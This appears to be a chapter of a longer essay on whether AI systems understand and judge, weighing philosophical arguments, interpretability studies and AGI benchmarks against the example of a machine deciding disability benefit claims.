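Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, did expect machines to make mistakes. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that understanding can be written down as explicit rules. He argued, roughly, that human skill doesn't consist in following rules, that computers can only follow rules, and that they will therefore fall short wherever skill is needed.

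He and his brother Stuart developed the claim about skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and see what to do. They had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him little attention for working through rules. One player's games are weak evidence, but most people who have watched an expert will recognise the description. An officer with twenty years' experience may sense that something is wrong with a file well before she can say what.

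Machine learning has since shown that a computer can learn a skill without anyone stating its rules. Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the 1992 edition of his book. He accepted that neural networks don't need stated rules, but pointed out that any set of examples fits many patterns. He doubted that a network would pick out the same patterns as people unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

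A machine that learns to refuse short letters is a good example of what Dreyfus had in mind. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they have no bodies but still generalise from text in ways that people usually find sensible. They have learned from a great deal of writing by people with bodies, which may substitute for much of what he thought was missing. Finding out how good a substitute it is requires testing the models on each task.

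Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was disturbed to find psychiatrists proposing that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain decisions even if computers could make them. He thought that understanding another person's troubles draws on having lived a human life, with its loves, losses and fears. Whatever a computer might learn, it would not have learned it that way, so it would decide about people on a basis foreign to them. He considered this wrong even when the decision was correct, so no test of a computer's accuracy could refute his claim.

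McCarthy had asked Weizenbaum what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point, because he accepted that computers could produce judicial decisions and that some would be right. In a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy replied that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people.

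McCarthy seems to be right about anything that people value solely for its results. A patient who recovers has got what he came for. Weizenbaum's claim is more plausible where people want something besides the result, but he would need to show what else they want from each kind of decision. A claimant who can't pay his rent may just want the money, and not care whether the office understands his fear of eviction.

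### Smith on reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew the distinction that writers on this subject now use most often, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He described it more briefly in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He used "reckoning" for calculation with symbols or other representations, without any commitment to the world they are about. Judgement, by contrast, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and fitted to the situation. He set several conditions for it:

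- The system must be oriented towards the world itself, and not just towards the representations it receives.
- It must distinguish appearance from reality, and treat reality as the authority when they conflict.
- It must have something at stake, and care whether it is right.

Smith argued that existing AI systems, however powerful, meet none of these conditions and therefore only reckon. To illustrate how judgement differs, he imagined seeing his cup of coffee leap two inches into the air. Because impossible things don't happen, he would take this as evidence that he had misperceived something and look for the mistake. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that there was an earthquake.

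He required the same willingness to doubt one's own categories, since no finite description captures everything relevant. He wrote that people entrust children to adults rather than to other children because a child can do everything he was told and still allow a disaster. At the benefits office, whoever decides a claim would have to notice that the form has no good place for an illness that comes and goes, and not decide the claim as if the form described the illness properly.

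The benefits office can test part of this. Suppose a typing error in the assessment has the warehouse worker lifting 400 kilograms. A good officer would assume someone had added a zero and ask for the original record. Many language models would probably flag the figure too. Smith could reply that the officer knows there was a real man and a real weight, while the model has only detected that the sentence is unlike those it was trained on. But if the model also requests the record, and changes its decision when the record shows 40, it is treating something outside the file as the authority. It is unclear what further orientation towards the world the office should require of it.

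The condition about stakes is harder to test. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) gave her own view that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She also wrote that there was still no approach to AI that had begun to address what building judgement would involve. That seems too strong for the first two conditions, because models can now search for sources, run programs and correct themselves when a program fails. It may well be right for the third, the condition about stakes, because nothing in this behaviour shows that failure matters to the model.

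Having a personal stake in a case can impair judgement. Courts disqualify judges who stand to gain from the result, and an officer whose bonus depended on refusals would be worse at her job. Smith asked for concern with truth and with the people affected, which is why he called judgement dispassionate. Such concern tends to make people check things when nobody is watching. An office could try to get a machine to do the same checks without that concern, but the office would have to think of what to check.

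### Pamuk's objection

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, accepts that Smith's ideal may be appropriate as a standard for intelligence, but objects that it doesn't tell anyone when to use a machine. Smith wanted people to use AI that lacks judgement only if they were prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data it relied on. But he admitted that people often fall short of his ideal. If they do, their capacity for judgement is a weak reason to keep them in charge. Pamuk argues that we also need to know how often and how well they exercise it, and what happens when they don't.

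She would instead compare how likely people and machines are to make mistakes in a given kind of decision, and how serious those mistakes would be. By that standard, a machine's reckoning might be good enough for some decisions that appear to call for judgement. She concedes that someone who frames the question this way may already have adopted the habit of thought that Smith feared, in which people are so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect nothing more of themselves.

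Smith has a reasonable answer to the point about human failings. An officer who decides forty claims a day by adding up scores is mostly reckoning, but she can stop when a file puzzles her, and a colleague can ask her to look again. Her capacity for judgement might be valuable even if she seldom uses it. The office can check how often officers stop and whether their decisions are better when they do. If officers never have time to stop, the office can't cite their capacity for judgement as a reason to keep them.

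Pamuk also points out that Smith gives no way to tell which tasks need judgement. She finds one possible answer in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who treats judgement as something citizens develop by taking account of one another's points of view. Political decisions would then need judgement, and purely technical ones wouldn't. But Coeckelbergh considers almost every use of AI political. Deciding how much evidence of illness to demand is political, but checking whether a form arrived before the deadline hardly seems to be.

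### Seven fault lines, and three tests of them

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more detailed case than Smith, specifically about language models. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage in how a language model works, and argue that the two differ fundamentally at every stage.

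| Fault line | What people have | What language models have, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | Text |
| Parsing | Recognition of a situation | Mechanical splitting of text into pieces |
| Experience | Memories, learned concepts, an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | No aims of their own |
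| Causality | Causal explanations and "what if" reasoning | Surface correlations |
| Metacognition | A sense of doubt and the ability to withhold judgement | No self-monitoring, and a need to answer every time |
| Value | Commitments, with real consequences for mistakes | Predictions of likely wording |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that a language model moves from one word to a likely next word without forming beliefs. They also extend Loru and colleagues' idea of epistemia, the illusion of knowledge. In their version, epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because nobody has evaluated the claims. The benefits office could therefore never show that it was free of the problem by scoring decisions, but it can examine some of the supposed differences separately.

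Their example of the grounding fault is a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". Someone in the room would hear a threat, while a model might read the words as a neutral remark. But an officer who decides from a file doesn't hear anyone's voice either. She does have her own experience of being tired, ill or in pain, which the model lacks. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never touched a body. Such a doctor shouldn't examine patients, but it is less clear that he would be bad at checking three colleagues' reports against a written criterion, which is much closer to what the officers do.

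The claim about metacognition is the easiest to test, and it is wrong in its absolute form. A model has to produce some text, but it can write that the file doesn't settle the question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss such statements as wording with no internal signal of confidence behind it. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found something like an internal signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but recognising a name suppressed this tendency. When it recognised a name but knew little else about the person, it could make up an answer.

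So models can monitor themselves to some extent, but this sometimes fails. The office can measure how often by asking the machine to report its confidence in each of its 1,000 decisions. If it is right on about 90% of the claims where it reports 90% confidence, the office can use these reports to send the low-confidence claims to a person.

Researchers can test for the causality fault by looking inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read from the model's internal activity which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model switched to moves that were legal in the new position. The model used a representation of the board to choose its moves, so it had evidently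 learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it gave valid routes nearly every time. But the map implied by its routes was full of streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed just 1% of the real streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A model can therefore score highly on ordinary cases with either a coherent or an incoherent picture of the situation, and the difference may only appear once something changes.

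### Cabitza and Colombo on what to compare

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, agree that people may mistake fluent text for knowledge, and that language models have no lived experience or responsibility. But they object to the comparison behind the seven fault lines. It compares a person who has a body, colleagues, instruments, records and institutions that catch her mistakes with a model that lacks the sources, tools, checks and users that surround it in practice. They argue that this setup creates much of the gap.

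People on their own also reason from correlations, misread situations and express more confidence than they should. Human knowledge is reliable largely because of written records, repeated experiments, hostile reviewers and division of labour. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope doesn't perceive and a database doesn't remember its past, yet both are indispensable to practices that produce knowledge. They also reject matching the machine's stages to human ones, arguing that splitting text into pieces is no more a version of perceiving a situation than the movement of a pen is a version of the legal argument someone writes with it.

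They illustrate their alternative with two clinicians who use the same language model. One consults it alone. The other uses it through a system that retrieves the relevant passages of an approved guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and countersign every claim before it enters the medical record. The second clinician's notes deserve more confidence, but an account that considers only what happens inside the model can't explain why, because the model is the same in both cases.

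Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called such additions partial mitigations that might even make the problem worse, by making the output more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible. That could easily happen where officers countersign anything that cites a source. It is less likely where they have the time and training to check the source, so the disagreement is partly about how well people will check.

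Cabitza and Colombo's argument also supports assistance much better than replacement. The second clinician verifies every claim, so even if the model understands nothing, someone who understands medicine has considered the case. If the machine replaces the officers, the surrounding practice still includes the people who wrote the criteria, who audit samples and who hear appeals, but none of them has considered the warehouse worker's claim by the time the refusal reaches him. The office can't cite their understanding unless it bears on his case at some point.

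### Understanding as what a system can do

Functionalists define mental states by the role they play, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whatever it is made of. On this view, understanding an illness means being able to draw the right conclusions about it, notice evidence against those conclusions, connect the illness with other things one knows and act accordingly. Functionalists hold that understanding requires nothing more, so a machine with internal states that play this role understands.

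The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment that supports this view. Surgeons replace an officer's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She goes on reading files and explaining her decisions as before. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends on biology must accept that hers disappears at some stage, although her behaviour never changes. Functionalists find that unbelievable. Their opponents reply that a perfect imitation of understanding is still an imitation, and that the example only makes it hard to tell when her understanding has gone.

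Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends functionalism, stresses that functionalists care how a system produces its answers, not just whether the answers are good. They can therefore deny that Block's machine, which has every reply stored, understands anything, because it has no internal states that combine and interact as thoughts do. They could say the same of the taxi model, whose implied map fails when it needs a detour. On this view, whether a particular machine understands disability claims is largely a question to settle by investigation.

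Functionalism's main difficulty is that it seems to leave out experience. An officer who has had a migraine knows something about migraines besides what conclusions to draw from them. But people say toddlers and dogs understand some things without first settling what they experience, and a male doctor can understand labour pain well enough to treat it. For most purposes, the functionalist account describes what people want from someone who decides their case, even if it doesn't cover everything that "understanding" can mean.

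### Evidence from inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory in neuroscience. It holds that most of the brain's activity is automatic, and that a small part becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

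A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. To find out what a middle layer's numbers represent, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in them would affect the model's final state, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and then applying the model's usual last step ranks words by how strongly the layer's state generally disposes the model to produce them, even if it isn't about to. The researchers call the patterns that correspond to the top-ranked words the J-space.

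Researchers asked the model to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained 9 and then 7. When the model read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space, though not necessarily in its answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the words found in its J-space. While the model was reading a passage in Spanish, they replaced its representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

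These results are hard to reconcile with the description of a language model as something that just picks one likely word after another. A single representation influenced the answers to several different questions, much as a person's belief about the language would. The results are also evidence of the flexible organisation that functionalists look for. But the method is incomplete because it mainly finds concepts that correspond to single words. Anthropic was also studying its own model, although Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an openly available model from another developer. This makes those findings less likely to be a quirk of Claude.

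Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark and see preliminary signs that the model monitors itself. They hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so they don't rule out machine consciousness. But they advise caution because Claude has no body or lasting memory of events, its sense of self differs from a person's, and it has little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain.

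The evidence can't settle the dispute with Searle. Given enough time, the man in his room could calculate the contents of the J-space with pencil and paper, and he still wouldn't understand the Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any experience accompanies the processing. Someone who believes that understanding requires experience can accept all their results and still deny that the model understands.

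For the benefits office, the method could eventually provide a better check than the machine's written reasons. Researchers might look for the concept of relapse while the machine reads the warehouse worker's file, replace it with recovery, and see whether a grant becomes a refusal. If it did, the machine would be using the right fact. The Spanish passage suggests that this check has a limit. The model kept writing in Spanish after the swap, so something outside the altered representations was guiding it. A bias against short letters could work the same way, and the researchers might see nothing wrong in the J-space.

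### Which decisions need more than robust performance

The Chinese room can help sort decisions by whether anything besides the quality of the answer matters. Its answers are always as good as a competent person's, so if someone could still reasonably complain after the room decided his case, the complaint must be about something else.

A claimant has no reason to complain if a system without understanding checks whether a claim arrived within three months of the claimant stopping work. In most disability claims, too, the lack of understanding gives no reason for complaint. The warehouse worker needs the office to recognise that one good day doesn't show he can work all week, and to keep recognising it when the facts or the wording change. He might also complain that nobody was there to answer for a mistake, but that is a complaint about answerability, which could also be missing if the machine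 had a rich understanding of illness.

A machine has to perform more robustly on unusual claims than on ordinary ones. To see that "none" under foot problems is misleading for an amputee, it must be able to question categories, as Smith required. Real machines may lack this ability, even though the imaginary room has it. The office can test for it with files that don't fit the form, without first deciding whether a machine that passes is conscious.

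It is different when part of what a person receives is somebody's consideration. Suppose the office has overpaid a widow by mistake and may forgive the debt out of compassion. If it forgives every debt above a certain level of hardship, a reliable machine could apply that rule. But if the office has promised that someone will consider her circumstances and decide whether to show mercy, sending her a letter from the Chinese room would not fulfil the promise, even if the whole debt were forgiven. An apology is similar, and so perhaps is the sympathy of Weizenbaum's psychotherapist. A strict utilitarian would object that only the widow's welfare matters, and that the debt is gone either way. Most people would probably still feel deceived if they learned that nobody had considered them.

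The borderline disability claims are the hardest to place. When the criteria allow either answer, choosing one partly settles how generous the scheme should be, which is a political question in the sense that Pamuk takes from Coeckelbergh. People could settle it in advance by deciding how much doubt to resolve in the claimant's favour, and the machine would then only need to apply their decision reliably. If they don't, the machine in effect makes policy claim by claim. It is then much less clear that robust performance is enough, because there is no agreed answer for the machine to get right.

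## Which standard of intelligence the machine is held to

Whether the contractor's machine is at least as intelligent as a person depends on which people he compares it with, on which tasks, and on what he counts as doing well. The machine runs on one of the strongest language models on the market, which can solve mathematical problems that none of the officers could follow. He may argue that if it is at least as intelligent as they are, it can surely decide a disability claim.

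In the office's trial, the machine made 130 errors in 1,000 claims and the officer made 110. Suppose that members of the public would make 250 after an afternoon with the criteria, and that the office's best specialist would make 60. The machine would then be much better than a typical person, perhaps slightly worse than a qualified officer, and much worse than the best specialist, with more than twice as many errors. The contractor could truthfully advertise it as "better than humans" by comparing it with a typical person.

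A system can also be good at one thing or at many. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, and an "expert" one does at least as well as 90% of such adults. The contractor's model might be an expert at mathematics but fall just short of competent at disability claims.

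Doing a task well is also different from learning it quickly. If the government decides that a carer's evidence should count as much as a doctor's, an officer can apply the change after reading a one-page circular. A classifier trained on old decisions might need thousands of new ones, even if it was as accurate as the officer the week before. Being able to do a task is also different from doing it reliably. A language model that decides a claim correctly in nine runs out of ten can evidently do it, but it would get ten such claims all right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

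### Definitions with and without a human yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

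GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for reasoning, and none for storing long-term memories. Both models are old, but their scores still show how uneven a machine's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading, because a system that scored 90% but stored no long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia.

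Their standard is higher than it sounds, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every tested ability, and many graduates would presumably fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, argues that the definition also has a gap, because it leaves open whether a system has an ability that it uses only when prompted.

For the benefits office, the equal weights are the bigger problem. A deaf officer would lose most of the 10% for hearing, even though her deafness would make no difference to her decisions on paper files. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile instead of just the total, and the office would also need to decide which entries matter for its work.

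In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that didn't depend on people. An IQ score ranks someone against a population, which they argued wouldn't work for machines because some could be many orders of magnitude better than others and each advance in technology would change the ranking. After surveying existing definitions, they proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

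They made this precise by imagining an agent that takes turns with an environment. At each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent's universal intelligence is its total over all environments that a computer could simulate:

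Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to favour agents that try simple explanations first.

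Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats it as a theoretical definition that can't be used directly on real agents. Describing the world in which officers decide disability claims would surely take more than 1,000 bits, so that world's weight in the score would be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Deciding every claim wrongly would therefore barely lower an agent's score. Such an agent would probably also fail in many similar environments, but the definition allows for one that doesn't.

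In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can reach any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differed from those it had already encountered. If two machines began with the same knowledge and both ended up making 130 errors, one after training on 500 archived claims and the other after 500,000, the first would be more intelligent by this definition.

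This definition applies to any system, but Chollet wanted to measure human-like intelligence, so he designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that assume as little as possible beyond the knowledge people are born with. A machine that starts with very different knowledge might learn disability law quickly and still do badly on these puzzles.

### Chess, conversation and the AI effect

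The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capacity as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics responded that it wasn't thinking. People who build AI often complain that such critics change the standard once a machine meets it. The critics can reply that the task turned out not to need the ability it was supposed to measure.

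The history of computer chess supports the critics. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and be able to do more than play chess. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a year later it won a match. It searched up to 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

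He had good reason to change his standard. His prediction about what else such a program could do was false, so either Deep Blue had general intelligence or people had been wrong about chess. Chollet explains why they were wrong. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability. A chess program's skill comes from its programmers' general ability, so it doesn't show that the program itself is intelligent.

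Conversation is a harder case than chess. Searle and Block published their objections in 1980 and 1981, decades before GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, so they didn't invent them to explain away its success. People who said in 2015 that only an intelligent machine could hold such a conversation, and now dismiss it as word prediction, are in a weaker position. They can't use the defence that worked for chess, because models that converse well can also write programs and solve mathematical problems. They could fairly reply that GPT-4.5 owed much of its success to its persona.

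A reasonable rule is to ask whether the critic named the missing ability, in a testable form, before the machine succeeded. Critics sometimes learn from a result, as Hofstadter did, so a later objection shouldn't be dismissed automatically. But the critic should then propose a new test, predict that the machine will fail it, and accept the consequences if it passes. The people the machine is being compared with should also be able to pass the test.

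This rule can't settle every dispute. Searle said well in advance what was missing, but no test of answers could reveal it, because he stipulated that his room's answers were perfect. The rule applies to enthusiasts as well as critics, so a developer breaks it if he decides that a test measures general intelligence only after his model has passed it.

### The dispute in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a February comment article in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they look for breadth across fields and real competence within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of thinking or superhuman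 ability, since no individual person has all of these.

They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

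Some of the disagreement is about which standard of intelligence to use. Critics object that language models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. A benefits office can mostly side with Chen and colleagues while its criteria are stable, since claimants don't care how long their officer took to train, but learning speed matters when the criteria change.

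Chen and colleagues are less consistent about whether humans are the standard. They define AGI by what humans can do, but they answer the objection that language models have no bodies by calling the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. The philosopher Daniel Story made this criticism in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He noted that an alien who communicates only by radio might be intelligent without meeting Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, also criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Either a human or a neutral standard is defensible, but switching between them can make the machine's task easier at each step of the argument.

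Quattrociocchi and Capraro, two of the researchers who described the seven fault lines, replied with Gary Marcus in a letter to Nature and then at greater length. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, isn't enough to establish general intelligence. Developers can train models on the benchmarks or on similar material, and the models may then do worse on real problems that differ only a little. The paper also argues, as Centaur's critics did, that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they hadn't seen before, but nobody takes this as proof of flexible reasoning.

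The warning about benchmarks is sound, and the trial on the office's own claims is one way to act on it. Their historical argument is weaker. They accuse Chen and colleagues of diluting the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of it. But Legg and Hutter measured only what an agent achieves, and deliberately left open how it chooses its actions. Anyone who adopts that definition can demand success in more kinds of environment, but can't object to the process that produced the success.

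In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. He argues that people designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text, which is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that this known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

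Probably no machine could meet that requirement, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. Knowing how developers trained a model doesn't explain why it refused a particular claim, just as knowing about evolution doesn't explain why an officer refused one. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's reasoning seems to imply that if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, they would no longer need to call people intelligent. He would presumably answer that the concept of intelligence is based on people, but then no evidence about machines could count in the same way.

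The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the point in the Daily Nous discussion. People in a grocery shop can tell at a glance that something is a fruit, but they should look more closely if they know someone has been making convincing imitations. In the same way, good answers are weaker evidence of a system's intelligence when engineers built it to produce such answers. A closer look could still show that the system is intelligent.

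### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Seven months after the Nature comment, a new result tested some of these claims. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in the series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's puzzles. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest public model.

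The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model retains from one turn to the next. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the standard harness, which still show a large improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

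ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of a game, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Comparing Astra with ordinary people who finished a level is sensible in a test of general learning, but it would be a strange way to choose a specialist.

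ARC Prize nevertheless declined to describe Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said the games don't represent the complexity of the real world because they have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

This could look like the AI effect, but ARC Prize mostly follows the rule about naming the ability in advance. When it launched the benchmark, it stated that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also expected machines to need more actions than people, and now reports that it was wrong. But it is only now working out what its next benchmark should test. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, an AI system's ability to build better versions of itself. Hardly anyone could pass such a test, so failing it wouldn't show that a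 machine was below the human level.

The result also counts against the claim, made earlier in the year by Quattrociocchi and his two colleagues, that current systems are brittle when they meet something new. Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people who finished them. The result leaves their doubts about reliability outside a controlled test largely unanswered. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is more immediately useful to the benefits office. The contractor will install a harness as well as a model, and the office should test the two together, with the same setup for notes and memory that it will use for real claims.

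### Asking more of machines than of people

Chen and colleagues think people demand more of machines than of one another. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues had already made this complaint about explanations in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worried that regulators would overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold machines to an unrealistic standard. The shoppers who gave false reasons for choosing between identical stockings are a reason to take this argument seriously.

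An officer explains a decision by giving the evidence, the criterion, and her reason for thinking the evidence doesn't meet the criterion. She isn't asked to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of machine decisions should take the same form, instead of describing the software's inner workings. The warehouse worker would find this more useful than a list of 70 billion parameters, provided the stated reasons were the real ones.

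Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. A common argument for stricter demands is that a machine makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose five of the office's 50 officers refuse anyone who writes a short letter. A claimant with a short letter has a one-in-ten chance of getting one of them, and if he applies again, he will probably get an officer who doesn't share their bias. A machine with that bias would refuse him both times, along with everyone else who writes a short letter.

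The machine can be worse than the 50 officers without making more errors. If the officers had many different prejudices, they might wrongly refuse just as many people, but the refusals would fall on different groups and a second application would often succeed. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raise a similar concern in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) about employers who all use the same hiring software, so that one arbitrary rule can exclude someone from a whole field of work. A disability claimant is in this position from the start, because there is no other office to apply to.

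Uniformity also makes prejudice easier to find and correct. The office can run a few hundred altered files through one machine and correct it once, whereas it would have to examine and retrain 50 officers. If the machine decides 100,000 claims a year, even an expensive investigation adds little to the cost of each. It is therefore reasonable to require much more testing of a machine than of an officer. Requiring a complete account of how the machine works is harder to justify, because the account might not show which claimants the machine gets wrong.

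### Why general intelligence is not a qualification

The officers probably got their jobs by passing a short examination and an interview. Nobody checked whether they would see that "none" under foot problems is misleading for an amputee, because nearly anyone who can read a medical report and apply a rule would see it. Machines' abilities don't go together the way people's do, as GPT-5's uneven scores illustrate. The office can hold officers and machines to the same standard and still need far more evidence that a machine meets it.

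Chollet accepts that performance on a task is a good measure when all anyone wants from the system is to do that task as originally specified. Checking whether a form arrived on time is such a task, and a simple program with no general intelligence can do it. Deciding disability claims is different, because new illnesses and treatments appear and the criteria change. A machine that learns new things quickly is more likely to cope, so the office has a reason to test the contractor's machine before a weaker one, and perhaps to expect better results from it on unusual claims.

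Intelligence doesn't make the machine an officer. A brilliant physicist from outside the office couldn't decide the warehouse worker's claim either. She wouldn't know the scheme or how the office had treated similar claims, and she might not be willing to apply a rule she thought foolish. She would also have no authority to decide. The office could teach her the scheme and then appoint her, but it would still check her decisions first.

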